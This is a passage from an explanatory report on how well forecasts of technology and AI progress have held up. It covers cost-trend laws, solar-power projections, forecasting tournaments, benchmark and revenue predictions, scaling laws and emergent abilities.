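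It is also hard to tell why some methods did better. Nobody assigned forecasters to methods at random, and people tend to use quantitative methods where good data exist. The advantage that Fye and colleagues found for quantitative methods could therefore come partly from easier subjects. Muehlhauser commissioned Mullins to do a follow-up study of long-range forecasts, but found that it had many of the same problems.

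A bigger problem for judging whether technology outruns prediction is that a review that starts from a list of forecasts can't count the inventions nobody forecast. It will therefore find many cases where people expected too much and few where they expected too little. Kott and Perconti acknowledge that they did not count these missed inventions, which they consider just as serious as false alarms.

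Between 2001 and 2005, the magazine *Technology Review* chose 40 emerging technologies that it said would "soon have a profound impact" on the economy and daily life. *Assessing public forecasts to encourage accountability* (Funk, 2017) compares these choices with later sales, mostly from 2015. Seven of the technologies were too vague to measure. Of the other 33, four had sales above $10 billion and 14 had sales below $100 million. Funk also looked for omissions and found that the magazine had missed at least eight technologies with sales above $10 billion, including smartphones ($400 billion) and cloud computing ($175 billion). Funk thinks the editors paid too much attention to university science and too little to the ways companies combine improving components into new products.

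How accurate a forecast looks also depends on when it is scored. One of the magazine's choices for 2001 was natural language processing, which had sales of only $1 billion to $5 billion when Funk checked, several years before the release of ChatGPT.

### Moore's law and Wright's law

Extrapolating a measured trend avoids some of these problems, because the forecast is a number and researchers can test the method from many past dates. In these tests, called hindcasting, they fit a formula to the data up to, for example, 1985 and compare its forecasts with what happened next.

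The two most successful formulas generalize observations about particular industries. Gordon Moore, a co-founder of the chipmaker Intel, predicted that the number of transistors on a chip would double every two years. In the general form of Moore's law, a technology's cost falls by a constant percentage each year. If the cost starts at C and falls at a yearly rate r, it will be C × (1 − r)^t after t years. A cost that falls 10% a year halves in about six and a half years.

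Theodore Wright, who studied the cost of making airplanes, proposed in 1936 that cost depends on experience instead of time. In his model, the unit cost falls by the same percentage each time the total number of units ever made doubles. If N is that total, the unit cost is proportional to N^(−w), so each doubling multiplies the cost by 2^(−w). With w = 0.32, for example, each doubling cuts the cost by about 20%.

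If Wright's law describes the cause of progress, a government can make a technology cheaper by buying more of it, whereas under Moore's law the cost falls at the same rate whatever the government does. But the laws are hard to tell apart in the data, because production usually grows exponentially too. Suppose production grows by 40% a year and cost falls by 10% a year, as Moore's law would predict. Cumulative production then doubles about every two years, and cost falls by nearly 20% with each doubling, so Wright's law fits as well.

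*Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2013) tested Wright's law, Moore's law and four alternatives on 62 technologies, from transistors to beer. Wright's law gave the best forecasts, and Moore's law was nearly as accurate. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) again found only a slight advantage for Wright's law. When one law's forecast was much too high or too low, the other's usually was too.

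Both laws become less accurate the further ahead they forecast. Nagy and colleagues measured errors on a logarithmic scale, so forecasting twice the true cost and forecasting half of it count as equal errors. The square root of this error grew by about 0.025 with each additional year ahead. Using data up to 2009, they forecast that electricity from home solar systems would cost 6 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2020, with an expected error of a factor of two in either direction. Their forecast for 2030 was 2 cents, with an expected error of about a factor of five.

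### Why the errors grow

In *How predictable is technological progress?*, Farmer and Lafond (2015) identify two sources of error in forecasts of technology costs. They assume that the logarithm of a technology's cost changes each year by a fixed average amount plus a random shock. Each shock shifts the cost in every later year, so the shocks accumulate. The forecaster also has to estimate the average change from past data, which adds further error.

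If the forecaster estimates the trend from m yearly changes and looks τ years ahead, the expected squared error is proportional to

τ + τ²/m.

The first term comes from future shocks and the second from error in the estimated trend, so more data reduce only the second. With five past changes, the expression equals 1.2 for a forecast one year ahead and 30 for a forecast ten years ahead. The typical error is proportional to the square root of the expression, so it is five times as large at ten years as at one.

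Farmer and Lafond tested the formula with more than 6,000 hindcasts for 53 technologies, looking up to 20 years ahead. The errors grew with time much as predicted, but they were larger than the simple version implies, because good and bad years tend to come in runs. A version of the formula that allowed for this matched the errors well.

They then used it to forecast the price of solar modules, which are the panels without installation. The price was $0.82 per watt in 2013 and had been falling by about 10% a year. Continuing the trend gives about $0.15 in 2030. Their formula implies a typical error of a factor of 2.8 by then, so the one-standard-deviation range is about $0.05 to $0.42. They estimated about a 5% chance that modules would cost at least as much in 2030 as in 2013.

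The method benefited somewhat from hindsight, because Farmer and Lafond started with 66 technologies and dropped 13 that had not clearly improved over the whole period. A forecaster at the time could not have known which to drop. One of the 13 was nuclear electricity, whose cost had risen. Relying on experts would not have helped in that case, because for several decades their forecasts of American nuclear costs were too low by a factor of about three.

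Technologies that improved faster also improved more erratically. The cost of DNA sequencing fell fastest, but its random variation from year to year was almost as large as the average yearly fall. AI trends are also very fast, so forecasters should not assume they will be as regular as slower trends, such as the price of beer.

### Solar power

Energy modellers had much better data on solar power than Kahn and Wiener had on most of their inventions, and still badly underestimated its growth. The International Energy Agency, which advises governments, publishes energy scenarios every year in its *World Energy Outlook*. In *A quick investigation of solar PV projections*, the energy researcher Jonathan Koomey discusses a well-known graph of these scenarios by Auke Hoekstra. Each year the agency raised its starting point to match the latest annual installations, then projected that installations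 would stay at about that level. Total capacity would then have grown in a straight line, but it was growing exponentially.

The modellers relied on more than intuition, unlike the participants in experiments on exponential growth. The main scenario assumed that governments would keep roughly their current policies, and Koomey infers that the agency's model treated policy as the main cause of growth. He also suspects that the model contained arbitrary limits on how much solar power a grid could absorb. But solar power would have become cheaper even if annual installations had stayed constant. Its cost had fallen by 20% to 25% with each doubling of cumulative production. At that rate, adding 100 gigawatts (GW) a year for 20 years to the roughly 500 GW installed worldwide by the end of 2018 would multiply the total by five and cut the cost by 40% to 50%, which should attract more buyers even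 without new policies.

In 2018 the International Energy Agency (IEA) projected that yearly solar installations would decline to 90 GW by 2035, which pv magazine's *IEA versus the reality of solar PV* (2018) criticized. In 2025 the world installed 634 GW. The agency did revise its views as evidence came in, raising a five-year forecast for all renewable power by 28% in one year, according to Carbon Brief's *IEA’s renewables forecast grows 76% in two years after ‘largest ever’ revision*.

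Lopez, Keiner and Breyer, writing in pv magazine in 2025, summarized a review of the agency's outlooks from 1993 to 2022. The projections of total energy demand were largely accurate, but those for solar power were far too low. All three work at LUT University in Finland and favor a fully renewable energy system, so they have an interest in showing that solar was underestimated. They expected the solar market to reach 1,000 GW a year between 2025 and 2030, and perhaps 3,000 GW a year in the 2030s.

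Øvrebø (2026), in *Kina-brems gir fall i ny solkraft*, reports that the IEA expects solar installations to fall 14% in 2026, the first drop in more than a decade. The main reason is that China now makes solar producers sell their power on the open market, at much lower prices than before. In August, the research company BloombergNEF, which tracks the industry closely, still expected 649 GW of installations for 2026, but by November it had cut its forecast to 556 GW.

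| Source and date of projection | New solar capacity per year |
|---|---|
| IEA main scenario, 2018 | 90 GW in 2035 |
| IEA net-zero scenario, 2022 | Peak of 657 GW in 2040 |
| Lopez, Keiner and Breyer, 2025 | 1,000 GW between 2025 and 2030 |
| IEA, 2026 | 547 GW in 2026, 632 GW in 2030 |
| BloombergNEF, November 2026 | 556 GW in 2026, 658 GW in 2030 |

The IEA's latest forecast for solar installations in 2030 is almost exactly what the world installed in 2025, so the agency is once again projecting little growth. *IEA forecasts 3.6TW of new solar PV by 2031* (Touriño Jacobo, 2026) reports the agency's total for 2026 to 2031, which averages about 600 GW a year. The forecast may be right this time, since BloombergNEF thinks several large markets are close to saturation, but the IEA's record gives no reason for confidence in it.

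Solar costs have followed a steadier path than installations. A new market rule can halt construction within months without making panels harder to manufacture. Kizhakedath (2026), in *Solar PV Installation Costs Fall 88% Since 2010*, reports that the cost of large solar projects fell in 2025 for the fifteenth year. An 88% fall over 15 years is about 13% a year, a little faster than the trend Farmer and Lafond used for modules alone.

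### AI, driverless cars and radiology

Some early AI researchers expected progress to come much sooner than it did. In 1958 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, who had written some of the first AI programs, predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion and would prove an important new mathematical theorem. A computer did not beat the reigning champion in a match until 1997, 29 years after their deadline. In 1965 Simon predicted that within 20 years machines would be able to do any work a man could do. Marvin Minsky, who co-founded MIT's AI laboratory, wrote in 1967 that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be substantially solved within a generation.

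These researchers had seen programs prove theorems in logic and solve puzzles within a few years of the field's beginning. They had no long record of progress to extrapolate from, and nobody knew how much harder the remaining problems were. By 1990 there was such a record for chess programs, and Kurzweil extrapolated from it to predict that a computer would beat the best human players by 2000. His prediction is a fair example of how a long record can support an accurate forecast, though chess programs were also much closer to the best players by then than when Simon and Newell made their forecast.

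In *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (2012), Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala examined 95 predictions, made over about six decades, of when human-level AI would arrive. More than a third gave a date 15 to 25 years away, no matter when they were made. Experts' predictions were much like everyone else's, and recent predictions were much like old ones that had already failed. Many of the predicted dates were still in the future in 2012, so Armstrong and Sotala could not measure how accurate those predictions were. But the dates varied so widely that most had to be wrong, and expertise apparently gave little help in choosing between them.

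More recent forecasts of particular uses of AI also gave dates that were too early. In 2016 Elon Musk said that a Tesla would drive itself from Los Angeles to New York by the end of 2017, and in 2019 that more than a million Tesla robotaxis would be on the road the following year. Neither happened. Waymo, Google's sister company, opened a driverless taxi service to the public in Phoenix in 2020, but took years to expand to other cities. A car that handles ordinary traffic well must also handle rare situations, and its mistakes can kill people.

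In radiology, the forecast of what AI could do was more accurate than the conclusion that radiologists would no longer be needed. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said in 2016 that "people should stop training radiologists now", because AI would outperform them within five years, or perhaps ten. In January 2020, Google researchers reported that their system had detected breast cancer on mammograms better than six radiologists in a test. Yet hospitals kept hiring radiologists, and in 2025 the New York Times reported that the Mayo Clinic had 55% more of them than in 2016. Hinton told the newspaper that he had been talking only about image analysis, and had been wrong about the timing but not the direction. Radiologists do more than read images, and the mammogram test covered only a small part of the image reading they do.

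AI forecasters have also underestimated progress. In 2014 Rémi Coulom, who wrote one of the strongest programs for the board game Go, guessed that a computer might need another ten years to beat the best players. Google DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the greatest professionals, in March 2016.

### Which way the errors lean

Forecasters do not generally expect technology to arrive later than it does. Fye and colleagues found that forecasters were as likely to overestimate the time an invention would take as to underestimate it. Farmer and Lafond detected no bias in their extrapolations up to 11 years ahead. Beyond that, progress was a little slower than the trend implied, though they had far less data.

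The IEA's projections of solar power were the largest underestimate here. Its modellers had a long record of exponential growth and assumed the growth would stop. Simon and Minsky, who expected too much, had no such record. Simple trend models often beat expert judgment when such a record exists, but they can't be used until somebody finds something to measure. They also can't predict an event like China's change of market rules.

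AI now has measured trends, but most are short. In Farmer and Lafond's formula, forecast error comes from future shocks and from not knowing the true rate of progress. The two sources are equal when a forecast looks as many years ahead as the data go back, and beyond that point uncertainty about the rate is larger. Researchers have measured AI time horizons only for systems released since 2019, so the accuracy of a forecast for the late 2030s would depend mainly on whether the growth rate estimated from those few years is right.

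## Forecasts of AI progress scored against outcomes

Forecasts of AI made since 2022 have mostly been too low, whereas forecasts of other technologies have erred in both directions. AI systems have scored higher on tests, and AI companies have earned more money, than most forecasters expected. The errors vary a great deal in size, though, and some forecasters were close to right.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

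In its 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 80 experts and 89 superforecasters about threats to humanity from AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. Of the tournament's 172 questions, 38 have resolved. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that each group assigned to results that AI systems later achieved.

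| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (multiple-choice questions on many subjects) | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

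The Olympiad, a contest for the world's best high-school mathematicians, was the biggest surprise. The median superforecaster expected AI to reach the gold-medal standard in 2035, and the median expert expected it in 2030. Across the four outcomes in the table, the superforecasters averaged a Brier score of 0.82 and the experts 0.58, where 1 is the worst possible score.

The same forecasters were too optimistic about climate technology, so general skepticism about technology does not explain their AI forecasts. For 2024, the median superforecaster expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 per kilogram and the median expert expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. The median superforecaster also expected machines to capture 320,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year and the median expert expected 600,000, but the actual figure was about 10,000. The experts were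 more optimistic than the superforecasters on both subjects, which made them more accurate on AI and less accurate on climate technology.

Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and both did much better than a sample of the educated public. But individual forecasters failed to beat two simple rules, one that predicts no change and one that extends the current trend. Such rules do well when questions are about slow-moving quantities or rare events that don't happen, as many of these were. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy a lot, though there was no sign that even the median beat the trend rule.

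The institute also found that the correlations between forecasters' short-run accuracy and their estimates of risk by 2100 were all close to zero, so the results did not help show whom to believe about human extinction. This is a fairly weak test, because many of the resolved questions had nothing to do with AI. Another batch of questions resolves in 2030, including one on whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will by then affirm that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly the full range of human mental abilities, exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and domain experts 9%.

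### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

Since June 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute has put questions about AI every month to a larger group of 339 experts from computer science, economics, the AI industry and policy research, 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public. Forecasts by economists and people in the industry hardly differed, although economists have a reputation for doubting AI and people in the industry for overselling it. Of 408 comparisons between groups of experts, 7.8% showed a statistically significant difference, and chance alone would produce about 5%. The public expected less progress than the experts on 71% of forecasts.

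Several of the panel's forecasts quickly proved too conservative. In a survey that closed on 20 December 2025, the median expert expected the best AI model to solve 14% of the hard problems in the programming benchmark LiveCodeBench Pro in 2026, and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had already reached 33% when the survey results were published.

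A reader pointed out in a comment on that article that the set contained only 15 hard problems, so GPT-5.2 had solved five. Earlier models had solved only one each, and three different problems in total. A score of five out of 15 is compatible with a true success rate from about 12% to 62%, so on its own it is only weak evidence against the forecast. But Todd puts the best score at 53% by the end of 2025, well above anything the median expert expected this decade.

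The panel was also too cautious about FrontierMath, a benchmark of extremely hard mathematics problems whose answers a computer can check. Only 23% of the experts expected AI to saturate it by the end of 2030. Todd, who joined the panel in August 2025 and was more optimistic than most, forecast a score of 32% for the end of 2026 and 97% for 2030. The best actual score was 40% at the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026.

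In April and May 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed experts and superforecasters about AI time horizons at an 80% success rate, which the evaluation group METR measures. The best model's horizon was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. The median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year, and the median superforecaster expected 3.5. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a figure of 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, according to the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026).

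The forecast for the end of 2026 was a reasonable extrapolation. Growth from 1.5 hours to 3.4 in a little over eight months is a doubling about every seven months, close to the rate over previous years. At that rate, the horizon would pass eight hours in the autumn of 2027. The median expert gave 2030, which is harder to explain, while the median superforecaster said 2028 and the median member of the public 2037. The medians of two questions can come from different people, so perhaps no single expert held both the 2026 and the 2030 view. But as a group the experts extended the trend for eight months and then assumed that it would slow sharply, much as the International Energy Agency did with solar power.

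In the same survey, the median expert thought it 80% likely that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. AGI here meant AI that outperforms a very good human professional at nearly all the useful tasks in every mainly non-physical job, at no more than five times the cost. If that happens, the median expert's central date for it was 2050 and the median superforecaster's was 2047.

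The panelists have changed their views only slightly. In 2025 and again in 2026, the institute asked them to rate AI's impact by 2040 on a ten-level scale that puts credit cards at level 7, electricity at 8 and agriculture at 9. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. Three-quarters of those who answered both times stayed within one level of their first answer. A few wrong benchmark forecasts need not change anyone's view of 2040 if benchmark scores are a poor guide to AI's effect on society.

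### People who expected fast progress

If the panel's errors came from excessive caution, people who expected faster progress should have done better. One test of this is a survey by the AI Digest, a website about AI developments, which asked its readers to forecast 2025 and received 421 replies. Most respondents had worked in or studied AI, usually for no more than five years. Half expected machines to be better and cheaper than human workers at every task by 2030, and three-quarters thought there was more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to something extremely bad, such as human extinction.

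Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, worked with the AI Digest to score the answers.

| | Starting value | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research problems; human expert = 1) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
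| FrontierMath | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | 0.45% | 2% | 0.6% |

The median forecaster did well on benchmarks, with two near-perfect answers, two that were too low and one that was too high. Some forecasters who underestimated scores on Cybench thought AI companies would avoid reporting high ones because skill at hacking would bring unwelcome attention.

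The revenue forecast was much worse. Part of the error came from the starting value, which included a figure for OpenAI that was several months old. The true total at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. But many respondents expected revenue to double or triple, which would have brought it to at most $19.2 billion, and it grew 4.8-fold. Even respondents who expected AI to transform the world within a few years badly underestimated its revenue over the next year.

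The respondents also forecast whether OpenAI would raise its ratings of how dangerous its models were. They gave a 60% chance for cybersecurity, 65% for the ability to act autonomously, and 30% for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI raised all three. The average Brier score is 0.26, slightly worse than answering 50% every time. Most of the error comes from the 30% forecast, because many respondents doubted that a model could help a novice create a biological or chemical threat.

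*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) predicted even faster progress, in a scenario where AI takes over AI research and becomes superintelligent within about a year. It is the main example of a detailed forecast that proved too fast. It predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the score rose only to 74.5%. OpenAI's valuation reached $500 billion about four months later than predicted, and AI sped up AI research less than expected.

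Their revenue forecasts, however, were too low. Lifland and Kokotajlo put OpenAI's annualized revenue at about $20 billion, compared with the predicted $18 billion. By September 2026 the gap was much larger. Todd notes that in the scenario, the top AI company was earning $38 billion a year by then, while in reality Anthropic was earning around $65 billion.

Lifland and Kokotajlo's headline figure, 65% of the predicted pace, is an average over categories of prediction. The average over individual predictions is 75%, and the median is 84%. They also found an error in a graph they had published with the scenario. Time horizons grew at 66% of the pace shown on that graph, but at 104% of the pace that a central run of their model would have given.

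The 65% figure should also not be read as a measure of overconfidence because Kokotajlo and colleagues chose 2027 as the most likely year for AGI, while their median dates were later. When a forecaster thinks something could happen soon but could also take decades, the most likely date comes well before the median. A story set at the most likely date will therefore usually predict events too early, even if the forecaster's probabilities are calibrated.

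By November 2026, part of the scenario no longer looked too fast. Lifland and colleagues calculated that, if METR's estimate of the recent speed-up at Anthropic is right, AI is already accelerating AI research as much as it does five months later in the scenario. METR's rough estimate is about twice the historical rate, and its researchers would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to three times the historical rate.

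In a September 2025 essay, *Failing to Understand the Exponential, Again*, Anthropic researcher Julian Schrittwieser extended METR's time-horizon trend and looked at scores on GDPval, an OpenAI benchmark of work tasks from 44 occupations. He predicted that AI models would be able to work on their own for a full eight-hour day by mid-2026, that at least one would match human experts across many industries by the end of 2026, and that models would frequently outperform experts on many tasks by the end of 2027.

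The first prediction came true early if a 50% success rate is enough, since METR estimated a horizon of about 12 hours in February 2026. At 80% success it failed, because the figure in May was about three hours. The second came true a year early on GDPval, where OpenAI reported in December 2025 that GPT-5.2 had equaled or beaten professionals in about 71% of comparisons. But those tasks come with complete instructions and involve no colleagues or customers, and Naam's figures from inside OpenAI and Google suggest that performance in real work is far behind. The third prediction is still open. On the measures Schrittwieser used, extending the trend gave good forecasts that were, if anything, slightly too slow.

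### Mathematics

No group of forecasters did well on mathematical research. In December 2024 AI Impacts, a project that studies the future of AI, surveyed people who had published at leading AI conferences, and it presented the results in *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. Todd reports that the median answer for when AI would solve a long-standing open mathematics problem, such as a Millennium Prize Problem, was about 2054. In September 2026, less than two years after the survey, OpenAI published an AI solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a Millennium Problem about the equations of fluid motion. The Riemann proof followed in November.

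In August and September 2025, experts on the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) answered a somewhat easier question, in which AI only had to give substantial help. Their 60% forecast for 2040 scores well, but LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) reports median probabilities of only 10% by 2027 and 20% by 2030. If the 2026 proofs count, these two forecasts get Brier scores of 0.81 and 0.64.

The experts' written reasons show what they got wrong. Many of those who gave low probabilities pointed out that mathematicians had solved only one of the seven problems in 25 years. Others argued that success in contests shows little about research. One mathematician wrote that a gifted student can solve Olympiad problems in an afternoon with known techniques, whereas a mathematician can spend a whole career on a Millennium Problem without solving it. The president of the Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers the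 prizes, had said in June 2025 that AI was "very far away" from saying anything serious about the problems. More optimistic experts replied that mathematics suits AI because one can check an answer, and that existing models combined with proof-checking software might be enough.

Todd made the same mistake as the pessimists, giving a 7% chance of a solution by the end of 2027. He expected a large gap between solving hard problems with known answers and having new insights. That was a reasonable guess, since good test results in radiology did not make AI a substitute for radiologists, but a mathematical problem requires only a correct proof.

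Some of the low probabilities had little to do with AI. The prize rules require at least two years between publication of a solution and an award, and in the one case so far the gap was more than seven. Many panelists therefore thought the 2027 and 2030 dates were almost impossible to meet, however good AI became. Rules also complicate the Metaculus question about AI solving a Millennium Problem, which requires AI to work independently. Alpöge guided Claude for much of the Riemann proof, so the proof may not count. Only 17 people had made a forecast on that question.

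Not everyone was surprised. A quarter of the panel's experts gave at least an even chance that AI would help solve a Millennium Problem by 2030. In July 2025 Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, forecast rapid progress in mathematics, and the AI critic Gary Marcus called his forecast "pure fantasy". When hundreds of people answer the same forecasting question, some will be right by luck, so a correct forecast matters mostly if the same person is right again. The institute plans to use the panel to identify people who are repeatedly right.

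### Forecasts that were right or too early

Most forecasters were right to expect little effect on economic output and employment so far. They deserve only modest credit, because a forecast of no great change in the economy over a year or two is nearly always right. The small effect is also consistent with AI revenue growing faster than expected. Superforecasters on the panel thought that the combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic would reach $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, but it reached $100 billion by July. That is still only about a third of one percent of the American economy, so AI revenue can grow several-fold in a year and remain too small to show up in national statistics.

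The panel does expect some effect later. The median expert forecast that US white-collar employment would grow 2% by 2030, compared with 6.8% if the previous trend continued.

AI company leaders have predicted several milestones too early. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) lists three such misses among prominent predictions for 2025. Dario Amodei of Anthropic said that AI would write 90% of code, Sam Altman of OpenAI said that AI agents would join the workforce, and Elon Musk called it "increasingly likely" that AI would become smarter than any single human, though nobody agreed on a test for this. The site covers only the most prominent predictions, so its tally of one success in five settled forecasts doesn't show how accurate leaders usually are.

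Todd judges them less harshly. In his comparison, superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress most, AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders were a little too optimistic. The two verdicts are compatible because the Ledger counts a prediction as missed whether it comes true three months late or never, while Todd measures how late it was. The Ledger would count a prediction for 2025 that came true in mid-2026 as a miss, even though it would be more accurate than most of the experts' forecasts in Todd's comparison.

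Todd has a stake in the answer because he argued in March 2025 that AGI had a significant chance of arriving by 2030, and many readers accused him of believing company hype. But he also scored his own five formal forecasts. Three outcomes fell within his stated range, and in the other two cases progress was much faster than he had predicted. His ranking of the other groups may not last, since the superforecasters on the panel now expect eight-hour time horizons two years earlier than the experts do.

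The leaders' boldest claims cannot be scored yet. Amodei predicted in January 2025 that AI would be broadly better than almost all humans at almost all things by 2026 or 2027. He later predicted that it could raise unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years. Altman expects AGI before Donald Trump's second term ends in January 2029. Leaders' good record on narrower capabilities may not carry over to these claims about general ability and the economy.

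### Can people predict AI?

Most forecasters have underestimated AI scores on popular benchmarks and, more recently, AI revenue and progress in mathematical research. This evidence is too narrow to show that people cannot predict AI in general.

How forecasters score depends heavily on what they are asked to predict. An analysis for Open Philanthropy of an earlier Metaculus tournament with prize money found that forecasters had underestimated progress on benchmarks but overestimated computing power, measures of research publications and, to a lesser extent, economic indicators. Companies train their models to do well on famous benchmarks, and a benchmark is worth asking about only while AI still does badly on it, which is when scores have the most room to rise. Questions mostly about benchmarks will therefore tend to make forecasters look as if they underestimate AI progress in general.

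Counting each error separately also overstates the evidence against the forecasters, because the same improvement in language models raised all four AI results in the 2022 tournament. If the four outcomes had been independent, their joint probability would have been about 1 in 32,000 by the superforecasters' estimates and 1 in 500 by the domain experts', low enough that either group ought to abandon its whole view of AI. If the outcomes were so closely linked that either all or none would happen, their joint probability could be as high as that of the least likely one, which is 2.3% for the superforecasters and 8.6% for the experts. The true figure is somewhere between. The superforecasters still did badly, but their errors are closer to one large surprise than to four.

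Most of the scored forecasts also come from a single period, when progress was speeding up. Todd says that in early 2025 nobody could tell whether the faster trend that began in 2024 would continue or fall back to the old one, and his forecasts were often halfway between the two. That was a sensible way to handle the uncertainty, and the same forecasts would have looked too bold if progress had slowed. A longer period gives a more balanced picture. In a 2016 survey, 352 AI researchers made predictions about 32 milestones. About six years later, Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* judged that the researchers had, on the whole, got the speed of progress "just right".

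The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel asked experts what percentage of panelists would, in 2030, choose each of three scenarios as the best match for reality. The average answer was 23% for the "rapid" scenario, in which AI writes prize-worthy novels and does years of research in weeks. The Forecasting Research Institute announced this as a 23% chance of rapid progress by 2030, and the result was widely quoted. But an expert might answer 23% either because they are certain that 23% of panelists will choose "rapid" or because they see a 23% chance that everyone will. Those are very different expectations, so the result as first announced should not count as a forecast of AI's speed. After critics pointed this out, the institute reworded the finding to describe the share of panelists.

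Critics also objected that even the "slow" scenario was ambitious and that there was no slower option. In the "slow" scenario, AI can do about half of the freelance programming jobs that take a person eight hours, and household robots can make coffee in some homes. The institute replied that panelists were choosing the closest match, so someone who expected less could still choose "slow". That is fair, but it means a vote for "slow" could come from someone who expects almost no progress. Neither problem affects the panel's forecasts of benchmark scores and revenue, the ones that turned out too low.

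A better test of whether people can predict AI is whether they improve after a mistake. Starting in 2021, Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher at Berkeley, organized contests to forecast benchmark scores. In the first, forecasters expected the best MATH score to be about 13% by June 2022, but it was 50%. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of AGI forecasting, notes that machine-learning researchers were better calibrated by the second year, while superforecasters kept underestimating progress. Todd says his forecasts also became more accurate after he corrected his errors at the end of 2025.

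The improvement in forecasts lasts only while the rate of progress stays the same. Cotra came third among the 421 people in the AI Digest's survey for 2025, then forecast time horizons for 2026 that looked much too low within two months. The AI Futures Project, which wrote *AI 2027*, has some of the most experienced forecasters in the field. In the summer of 2026, its *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reported better evidence but only slightly shorter timelines. Kokotajlo, the team's most optimistic member, put a 50% chance on a superhuman AI researcher before 2029. By November, every member of the team thought 2027 was a likely date for one.

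Extending trends has nonetheless worked very well for some people, even over several years. Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, finds that the technical predictions in Kokotajlo's 2021 story *What 2026 Looks Like* mostly held up. They included chatbots that write notes to themselves while reasoning, and the approximate size of the largest training run in 2024. The political and cultural predictions mostly failed. Nardo thinks people with good records earned them by taking straight lines on logarithmic graphs seriously, even when the results sounded like science fiction. How AI develops now depends more on governments, markets and public opinion, and nobody has a comparable graph for those.

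## Measurements of AI progress and how far its trends can be extended

Some AI forecasters have predicted well by extending straight lines on logarithmic graphs, but only while the trends held. How long a trend holds depends a lot on what is being measured. Some of the best-known benchmarks are also close to saturation.

### Smooth losses and uneven skills

The steadiest relationship in AI is between the computing power (compute) used to train a language model and the model's training loss. During training, the model predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) in a huge body of text. The loss on each token is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next, so better predictions mean a lower loss. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and colleagues at OpenAI found that the average loss fell by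 about 11% with every tenfold increase in compute, over a range of more than a millionfold.

Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind fitted a more detailed formula to over 400 models in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022):

L = 1.69 + 406/N^0.34 + 411/D^0.28

L is the average loss, N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) and D is the number of training tokens. However large N and D become, the loss can't fall below 1.69, the irreducible uncertainty of the text, because nobody can always guess a writer's next word. A model with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion training tokens should have a loss of 1.94. Ten times the compute, split evenly between a larger model and more text, should reduce the loss to 1.86. The typical probability the model gives to the correct token would rise from 14.4% to 15.5%.

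Those numbers are very predictable but are little help in predicting what the larger model will be able to do. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) shows that the company accurately predicted GPT-4's final loss from models that had used at most a ten-thousandth of its compute, and also predicted its success rate on a set of programming problems. But on a test of whether a model can ignore hindsight when judging a decision, earlier models had done worse as they got larger, and GPT-4 reversed the trend.

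For several years researchers argued about whether such surprises were real. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Jason Wei and colleagues called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, so that extrapolating from the smaller ones would not have predicted it. For example, small versions of GPT-3 almost always failed at three-digit addition, but larger versions started getting it right. Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that the jumps mostly came from the scoring. More than 92% of the emergent abilities they looked at in a large collection of tests appeared under two scoring rules, one of which gives no credit unless the whole answer is correct. Suppose a model must get five digits right, and its accuracy on each digit rises from 50% to 80% to 95%.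 Its chance of a fully correct answer rises from 3% to 33% to 77%, which looks much more sudden.

This explains many of the jumps, but it only helps a forecaster who knows in advance which smooth quantity to track and how it converts into the result that matters. A bank whose software an AI might attack needs to know whether the attack would succeed, which a partial-credit score doesn't measure. Some jumps also remain under smooth scoring. Zhengxiao Du and colleagues found in 2024 that on some tasks models stayed at chance level, even when scored this way, until their loss fell below a threshold.

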